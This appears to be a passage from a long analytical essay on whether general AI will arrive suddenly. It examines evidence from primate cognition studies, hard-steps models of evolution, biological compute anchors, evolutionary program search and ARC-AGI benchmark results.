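| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Average for physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| Average for social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The averages match the researchers' prediction almost perfectly, but they depend heavily on two tests. One was a single trial of fetching a reward with a stick, in which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 per cent of the children. Without that trial, the physical averages would be about 73 for the children and 67 for the chimpanzees. The other test, social learning, had just three trials, in which participants saw someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. Without those, the children's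 lead on social tasks would fall from 38 points to 20. The children would still be much further ahead on social tasks than on physical ones, but the contrast would be less clear-cut.

Herrmann's team noticed that the children also did better on causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. They allow that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind.

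The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and had had much longer to learn. It therefore shows what abilities children have when their education begins, but leaves open whether a general advantage appears later as the brain matures. The apes also had to learn from human demonstrators, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The researchers reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the partner was a human or a member of the animal's own species.

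*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that later work with bonobos found the same main contrast. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) is harder to interpret. It reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. An ape's larger brain may bring little general advantage, or the tests may be too coarse to detect one. If they are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks doesn't mean much either.

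### How the three positions fare

Yudkowsky's premise that a modest change to a brain can have vast consequences is fairly well supported. Our brain follows the ordinary primate plan, and small changes to its growth could account for much of its size. The idea that the change made each individual mind better at everything has less support. Two-year-olds are not clearly better than chimpanzees at physical problems, and their largest lead by far is in copying a solution that someone has shown them. The breadth of adult abilities, on which his argument relies, may come largely from what people learn by copying others.

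Christiano's argument gets the most support from the finding that brain growth was uneven and sped up in later species, as one would expect if selection for intelligence became stronger or brains became more useful. This makes a jump without a cliff more plausible, and so raises the probability p in the earlier bound from Bayes' rule by an unknown amount. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that selection had largely ignored the relevant abilities until then. The primate comparisons suggest that innovation, tool use and social learning rose with brain size in many lineages, so the later change would have to be stronger selection on these abilities rather than the first selection on them.

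The growth of brains over millions of years and the children's huge lead in social learning both support Pope's account of gradual brain growth followed by a cultural take-off. The order of events is less certain. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills had probably not yet appeared in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, when brains were already growing, which fits Pope's account. But González-Forero's model produces this growth only if something like cumulative culture is already present. If so, culture and brain growth reinforced each other over a long period, and it makes little sense to ask how much of the jump each caused.

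More fossils may not settle what selection acted on in human ancestry. Skulls preserve the size of a brain but hardly any of its wiring, and the teaching that went with stone tools did not survive with them. Geneticists can list the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA and test what some of them do to growing cells, but they can't measure how much each change improved an ancestor's thinking or tell whether it spread for that reason. We would expect brain size to increase slowly and then faster if selection had shifted towards intelligence, if better learning had begun to bring greater benefits, or if culture had made the benefits of large brains outweigh their drawbacks. To separate these histories, researchers would have to know how many more children a slightly better learner raised in a band of *Homo erectus*.

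## How much search it takes to find general intelligence

Evolution eventually produced general intelligence without foresight, whatever selection was acting on in our ancestry. Some engineers and philosophers conclude that people, who can plan ahead, should be able to build general intelligence too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and the second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

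This is an argument that AI can reach human level, not that it will do so suddenly. But the amount of search that general intelligence requires also affects how suddenly it might arrive. If it requires little, a small project might find it on existing hardware, with few earlier signs. If it requires an enormous amount, it is more likely to arrive after computing power has grown visibly for a long time.

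*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that intelligence is not very difficult to produce, so engineers will probably manage it by some method of their own. This version assumes that a problem blind selection can solve fairly easily is not extremely hard for people, an assumption that needs support from outside the evolutionary record. In the second, more literal version, people will be able to rerun evolution once computers are fast enough. Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve, so that most planets with life would produce it, and the obvious evidence for this is that it evolved here.

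### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. If there are enough planets, it will still evolve on a few, and everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on one of them. They will find that it evolved on their planet, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. Estimating the odds from that finding is like estimating the odds of a lottery by asking only the winners whether they won. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises because only some possible worlds contain anyone to make the observation.

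Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. In one of their test cases, a fair coin toss determines how many people will exist. If it lands heads, ten people wake in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people wake in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room number is ten or lower.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number then favours heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent of people do if it lands tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. You therefore start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing a low number only brings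 you back to even odds.

| Chance of heads | Before seeing the room number | After seeing a low number |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | About 99% |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | About 1% | 50% |

Self-indication almost guarantees that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. If intelligence arises on most living planets, there are 10^1000 times as many observers like us as there would be if it arose on one in 10^1000. Even if all our other evidence favoured the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the first would still be favoured overall by a factor of 10^976. There are limits to how easy it could be, because if intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would live on planets as old as ours.

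This is a lot to conclude about brains from the mere fact that we exist. The same reasoning also makes us certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially gave that any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some philosophers will accept such results, but they also work out what follows for those who won't. With self-sampling alone, we can learn almost nothing from our own intelligence about how hard it was to evolve, so we need other evidence, of a kind that observers were not bound to find.

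### Clever animals in other lineages

Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they aren't guaranteed to find clever animals in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One crow, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem comparable to the great apes in some tests.

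We know from these animals that complex learning and tool use each evolved several times from very simple beginnings, so probably neither was a nearly impossible step. Ruling out a step we might have suspected lowers the total probability that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom point out gaps in this evidence. An octopus may think by methods that cannot be extended to a human level. All these lineages also started with neurons, which evolved only once, so the lucky step could have come earlier. Similarly, eyes evolved many times and look very different in flies, octopuses and people, but they all depend on proteins and control genes that the animals' common ancestor already had.

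No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve because humans took over the planet so quickly. The first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent a second from evolving, in which case observers will usually find themselves alone even if minds like theirs evolve easily. In a set of slides on the same problem, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, or our worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

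The evidence is therefore strongest for the long stretch from the first nervous systems to something like a crow, and weakest for the last stretch, which matters most to arguments about takeoff.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter looked for another clue in the timing of evolution. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for roughly another billion years. Carter saw no reason that intelligence should take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it usually evolved much faster, we should probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time.

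In his model, the path to intelligence includes a number of hard steps, each of them against the odds in the time allowed, as he puts it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Every step has a small, constant chance of happening each year once the previous one is complete. The chance of finishing n such steps by time t is then proportional to t^n. So if we consider only planets that finish within their habitable lifetime T, the share that have finished by time t is

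(t/T)^n.

Humans appeared when Earth had used up about 80 per cent of its habitable time. With seven hard steps, about 21 per cent (0.8^7) of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, the figure is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. We can therefore rule out histories that needed luck hundreds of times.

The average time of the last step is nT/(n + 1), which equals 0.8T when n is 4. Watson (2025) argues in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that four steps is too many, because some steps took a long time to have an effect. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up in the atmosphere after organisms first produced it by photosynthesis. Complex cells (eukaryotes) took more than a billion years to diversify and help reshape the planet. If the next hard step could not occur during about 1.5 billion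 of these years, the best fit falls to two or three steps, including the origin of humans.

The timing of events in Earth's history limits how many hard steps there could have been, but not how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares the problem to opening five locks by trial and error within an hour. In the rare attempts that succeed, a lock that would take a million years on average opens about as quickly as one that would take ten hours, because any attempt that takes more than an hour fails. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a single step that was extremely improbable.

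The model is more informative about when such steps occurred. Suppose there were seven, and the last was the emergence of humans. The other six would then be scattered at random over about 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the six million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in that time. This counts against the idea that the human mind required a long series of very unlikely steps after the split, but it allows for one.

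In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) doubt that there were any hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for us, for example by accumulating enough oxygen. If so, Carter's inference would fail, because evolution would have been slow for a reason unrelated to luck.

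Supporters of hard steps usually look for events that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of eukaryotes. Mills and colleagues argue that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace. A small amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria some 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had lived and died over half a billion years ago, we would probably never have discovered them. The first group to make an innovation may also fill the available niche, or change the environment so that no other group can repeat the innovation.

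Mills and colleagues apply this to humans as well. All eight lists of hard steps they compare include our species, but most of the abilities behind technology exist in other animals to a lesser degree, and our ancestors may have helped to drive rival hominins to extinction. Watson still counts humans as an unlikely step, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, maintains that three to nine hard steps explain most of the record reasonably well, or fewer if delays took up some of the time. Astronomers might settle part of this, since Watson says the hard-steps model is in trouble if planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life turn out to be common.

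Most of the candidate steps are irrelevant to AI. An engineer with electricity and computer chips does not have to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell, however improbable they were. The steps that would matter are the origin of nervous systems and the final step to humans. If that final step was hard, the model doesn't show whether the rare event was a change in the brain, as Yudkowsky might expect, or a change in social life or in what selection favoured, which would fit Pope's or Christiano's views better.

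### The evolution anchor

Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution, if that would work, by counting neurons. They allow for 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, which makes 10^24 neurons, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^18 human neurons in the world. Simulating a neuron might take anything from about one operation a second to ten billion, depending on the detail. To simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, a computer would need between 10^34 and 10^44 operations a second. They give the lower figure as 10^31, but their own inputs don't support anything so low.

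Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the same idea into part of a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compares the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, with six quantities from biology. Her evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. At any moment they perform about 10^25 operations a second, most of them in nematodes, a group of tiny and extremely numerous worms. Evolution has lasted about 10^16 seconds since then, so

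10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

This figure agrees with the neuron count above if each neuron takes about one operation a second. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 10 per cent. She put more weight on hypotheses in which developers train a neural network roughly as powerful as a human brain, which she estimated would take between 10^31 and 10^38 operations. The range is wide because she did not know how long the network would have to work on a task before receiving feedback on its performance.

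In September 2025, the largest published estimate for training a single AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations. The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10^14 times larger. If training computation grew fivefold every year, it would close the gap in about 20 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, which would close it in nearly 26 years.

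Neither rate can continue for that long without radically better hardware. A current AI chip performs about a trillion operations per joule of energy. At that efficiency, 10^41 operations would use 10^29 joules, about a billion years of the world's present electricity supply. Literally rerunning evolution is therefore impractical, and the argument that we could copy what evolution did depends on finding a way to do it with far less computation.

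Engineers should need less computation than evolution used, because evolution was not directed at saving computation or even at producing intelligence. Much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and in dangerous environments few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. Engineers could select directly for reasoning and use tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say the size of the reduction is unknown and could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

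Other corrections raise the estimate, so 10^41 is not a safe upper limit, even for a copy of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects several of these corrections. The anchor counts the operations in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Simulating the whole Earth might raise the figure to 10^45, or to 10^60 if the simulation had to follow individual molecules. Observation selection effects could add as many as six orders of magnitude, because if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, we should expect to need about a million reruns.

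### Does the number matter?

Yudkowsky thinks such figures have almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written in 2021, he begins with Moravec, whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for about 2010. He argues that the computation a task requires depends on the method, and that people will not build AGI the way evolution did. A better idea can cut the computation needed by a huge factor, and researchers will keep looking for one. Separately, he thought the dates in the forecast were too late.

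Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics have pointed out in Cotra's approach, but defends the anchors as a way to set limits on when AI might arrive. Cotra was not predicting that anyone would rerun evolution. Karnofsky argues that if even a very wasteful method would become affordable by some date, it would be surprising if nobody had found a better one by then. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, but it only works if the wasteful method would succeed at the stated cost, and the missing environment and the selection effects call that into question.

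By 2026 each side had been partly right. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI has continued to improve fairly predictably with more computation and better algorithms, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which favours Cotra. But her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks far too late. Her largest mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make computation only about 30 per cent more effective each year, when the real gain was closer to threefold. She and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected computation and algorithms together to improve AI training by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Davidson's version gives a date of 2030 once these numbers are corrected.

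The evolution anchor had little to do with this mistake. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. Anyone who quotes 10^41 as what AI "needs" therefore overstates the anchor's importance to the original forecast.

AI developers have already passed the lifetime anchor, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The largest model in the 2025 estimate had used about 500 times as much. The first models to pass 10^24, in the early 2020s, could not do most of what an adult can do, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough by itself, at least with the methods of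 that time. Cotra had expected this. She raised her median for this anchor to about 10^28 because human technology is often less efficient than nature, and still gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

One explanation is that a child's brain starts with a learning system that evolution has already designed, while developers start with random parameters and a much cruder design. In that case, developers have to make up for some of evolution's search. Yet they have built AI systems with fairly broad abilities using about a hundred-trillionth of the compute in the evolution anchor, so they can't be repeating much of that search directly. This is partly because gradient descent is a far better search method than mutation and selection, and partly because language models learn from text written by people, and so start from the results of the search that produced human minds.

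### Evolution-like search on computers

Researchers have also run small versions of evolution on computers. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Some programs soon evolved to use the copying code of others, and then others evolved to resist these parasites. But after a while little fundamentally new appeared, and later artificial worlds have tended to plateau in a similar way.

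In 2003 Richard Lenski and his colleagues used a related system, Avida, to study how a complex ability can evolve. They rewarded programs for performing logical operations, ranging from simple ones to a much harder one that needed many instructions. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. This is an experimental example of the threshold in the two-trait model, because the hardest operation evolved only when useful steps led up to it. It also gives us reason to doubt that more computation alone would have moved Tierra past its plateau.

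The newer systems get their variants from language models rather than random errors. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also sped up part of the training of Google's language models, cutting total training time by about 1 per cent.

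The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, applies the same approach to an AI agent that writes software. The agent edits its own code, and the system archives the versions that still work, including some that perform worse than the best so far. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20 to 50 per cent. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, needed only about 150 trials to find a better way of packing 26 circles into a square.

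| System | What varies | Basis for keeping variants | Source of new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Survival and copying | Random errors |
| Avida | Self-copying programs | Copying, with rewards for logical operations | Random errors |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Automatic test of the solution | Language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a software agent | Working code and share of programming tasks solved | A language model |
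| ShinkaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Automatic test of the solution | Language models |

None of these systems selects for general intelligence. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, because an agent that is better at programming is also better at modifying itself, but its target is still a score on programming tasks. The search improves the code around the agent's language model, such as the tools for viewing and editing files. It leaves the model itself unchanged, so the search did not produce the general abilities that the agent had at the start.

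An evolutionary search that needs 150 attempts rather than millions is still impressive, and it is a real example of the savings that the argument for rerunning evolution requires. But most of the savings come from using a model trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, which rarely produces nonsense. To measure how much search it takes to find general intelligence from scratch, researchers would have to start without that human knowledge, and nobody who has done so has evolved anything close to general intelligence.

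## Whether AI developers aim at general intelligence

Christiano expects smooth progress because AI developers, unlike natural selection, will aim at usefulness all along. Whether they do depends on the optimisation process. Developers adjust a model's parameters during training, choose between trained models, and then compete with each other for customers. Each process has its own measure of success, and none of these measures is general intelligence.

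### Three levels of target

A language model's training usually begins with pretraining, in which gradient descent improves its predictions of the next word in a huge collection of text. The loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p is 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 5 per cent, it is 3.0. The formula is the same for a cake recipe and a mathematical proof, so it gives no extra weight to the words that took the most thought to write.

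Developers then train the model on problems whose answers a program can check. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate any field if the model already knows enough about it and there is an exact measure of correctness. Mathematics and programming often meet both conditions, but choosing a good research question doesn't meet the second, because no program can score the choice.

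At the second level, developers compare candidate models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Design changes that raise the scores go into the next model. This is much like Belyaev's fox breeding, except that developers select for benchmark scores rather than tameness.

At the third level, companies compete for users and revenue. A product that earns more attracts more investment, and rivals copy it. This level most resembles natural selection, because nobody designed the measure of success. But the resemblance is limited, because investors will pay for results years away and companies can copy a rival's methods.

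| Level | What varies | Measure of success | Who chose the measure | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's parameters | Predicted words, then correct answers | Developers | Breeding for a score |
| Choice of model | Designs and trained models | Benchmarks and internal tests | Developers and test designers | Breeding for a score |
| Competition | Products and companies | Users and revenue | Nobody | Natural selection |

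Christiano's argument is mainly about the second and third levels, since he accepts that a single training run can shift abruptly towards a skill it had not been optimising for. A reply under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* adds that his argument works even if developers are no better at optimising than evolution, as long as they have a different target.

Competition gives companies a reason to build models that can do many kinds of work. A chimpanzee gains little from being able to live as other species do, but a company can sell one model to lawyers, programmers and teachers, so each new kind of work spreads the training cost over more customers. However, customers pay for the work a model does, not for its ability to learn new work, and a company can add occupations one at a time by collecting data and building tests for each. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation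 will spread in this way, starting where developers can profitably assemble the data, computing power and labour. A model that covered a thousand jobs this way would be very useful, but it might be poor at learning another.

### Why general intelligence is hard to measure

Developers could select for general intelligence directly if they had a way to score it. The best-known formal proposal is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It gives an agent π the score

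Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A chess program would get a poor score, because it would fail in almost every environment except chess.

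Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K is uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these would still be running when we checked, and no general method can tell whether they will ever produce the right output. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and estimate it by testing agents on randomly generated programs.

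The weights are a problem too. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can completely change how agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are better, to justify the weights. The weights matter if the formula is to serve as a target, because a program that simulated a hospital might need many millions of bits, so learning to run a hospital would add practically nothing to an agent's score.

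François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In outline, it is the average over a range of tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

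Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but if neither knew anything relevant beforehand, the first learned 100,000 times as efficiently.

Chollet warns that developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, with hardly any ability to generalise, if they give it unlimited prior knowledge or experience. Benchmarks mostly measure skill, and customers mostly see skill, so a process that selects for skill will produce generality only when that is the cheaper way to get skill. This might happen, since collecting data for every task separately is expensive.

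His definition is no easier to use as a training objective, because nobody can measure how much relevant prior knowledge a large model has. He therefore designed a test on which prior knowledge should not help much.

### A test of generality becomes a target

The test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20 per cent by brute-force search over hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, when a competition offering $600,000 for scoring above 85 per cent drew more than 1,430 teams.

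Larger language models made little difference. Chollet told The Decoder that even GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 per cent, despite a massive increase in size. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. In his announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but he still considered the result a surprising and important advance.

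ARC Prize now believes that the leading models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model will have practised on puzzles much like those in the private test. ARC Prize's evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. If ARC Prize is right, training produced skill specific to a test that was designed to measure generality.

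ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player must discover what each move does and what counts as winning. The score for each completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves a typical successful human needed and a is the number the AI needed, with a cap for unusually short solutions. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would get 4 per cent.

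When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, so it must have left most levels unfinished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The models got all these scores with a minimal harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember. With a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

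ARC Prize regards this as meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not as AGI. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It also wrote compact notes on the rules of each game, in a notation it invented as it played. In February, Chollet had expected a model to take about a year to master the benchmark. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he now thinks progress is twice as fast as he had predicted, and has brought forward his forecast for AGI.

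Alternatively, the early scores may have been misleadingly low. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked how Sol could help train another model and work on research mathematics, yet fail at games that most readers could beat. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

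One odd result from Astra fits this explanation. On the minimal harness, it scored 17.5 per cent when set to reason a little and 35.2 per cent when set not to reason at all. Perhaps, with private reasoning switched off, it put more of its thinking into the notes, which carried over to the next move. But memory can't be the only explanation, because the rise to 62.7 per cent happened on a minimal harness. Better note-taking may account for part of that rise.

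Sceptics suspect that developers aimed at the test. Chollet had warned in February that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted it. ARC Prize tries to guard against this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them different from the public ones. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the games, but outsiders can't rule it out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This objection is stronger against the 99.9 per cent score than against the 62.7 per cent score, because ARC Prize uses the same simple prompt for every model on its minimal harness.

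Even without such preparation, the games may test too narrow a range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Other tests can help to decide between these readings, since a large rise in general intelligence should improve scores on many of them. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra came first among 268 models on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol. Astra made fewer factual errors than Sol and did better at long office tasks, but did worse on banking support and scientific programming.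 So Astra probably became much better at learning unfamiliar games, but not better at everything.

GPT-6 Astra may not even have met OpenAI's standard for AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show whether it did, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on professional tasks.

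### Proxies and missed improvements

In *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, tristanm says Christiano's argument relies on developers optimising directly for intelligence, which they don't do. They have mostly used narrow proxies, and tristanm doubts they will find a true measure of intelligence without much better theories of it.

Christiano can reply that his argument only requires developers to aim at usefulness, not intelligence. But by his own rule, only what developers aim at should change smoothly. If they aim at usefulness, general intelligence is a by-product and could jump, as long as the jump did not immediately make the AI more useful. This is unlikely in a finished product, where customers would soon notice a large jump. It is more plausible inside a laboratory, where a model may have abilities that nobody has yet tested or found a use for.

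In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo puts the probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems at 30 per cent. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*, and Ngo says other sciences have made oversights just as large. He also doubts that we would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees if we had never seen an example. AI developers do have the example of humans, but he thinks we have learned little from it about how intelligence works.

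He gives three reasons to expect such oversights to matter more in AI than in most technologies. All three arise because optimisers do most of the detailed design.

The first is that computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed. Suppose an AI's ability equals its computing power, and an insight adds 10 to that ability. The gain is then 10 no matter when someone finds it. But if the insight doubles the AI's ability instead, finding it adds 10 when computing power is 10, and 1,000 when computing power is 1,000. Ngo's best guess is that AI used to be closer to the first case and is now closer to the second, which would mean that the longer developers miss an idea, the bigger the jump in ability when they find it.

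Second, developers understand little of what goes on inside a neural network, so their intuitions may not lead them to the ideas that matter. Third, developers may know which ability they want but be unable to specify it to the optimiser, because they lack good feedback or suitable training environments. Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification. Developers would then train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the resulting skills generalise, as he says happened with GPT-3. General ability would be a by-product, as it may have been in human evolution.

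Ngo accepts that such failures may not have affected the field as a whole so far, but he expects them to become more serious as AI systems generalise more widely in ways we don't understand.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is a useful test case. Researchers found in 2022 that models solved more problems when asked to write out their steps, and in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this the key innovation that gave language models some ability to deal with truly new problems. Developers took about two years to fully exploit this simple and powerful idea. That is quick compared with evolution, but at the growth rates mentioned earlier, of 3.6 to 5 times a year, the computation used to train the largest models would have increased by a factor of 13 to 25 over those two years.

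Aiming steadily at a goal can also lead a search away from it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. One version of their search kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished somewhere earlier robots had not. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, the first version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. The robots closest to the exit were often in a dead end, because the route to the exit first led away from it.

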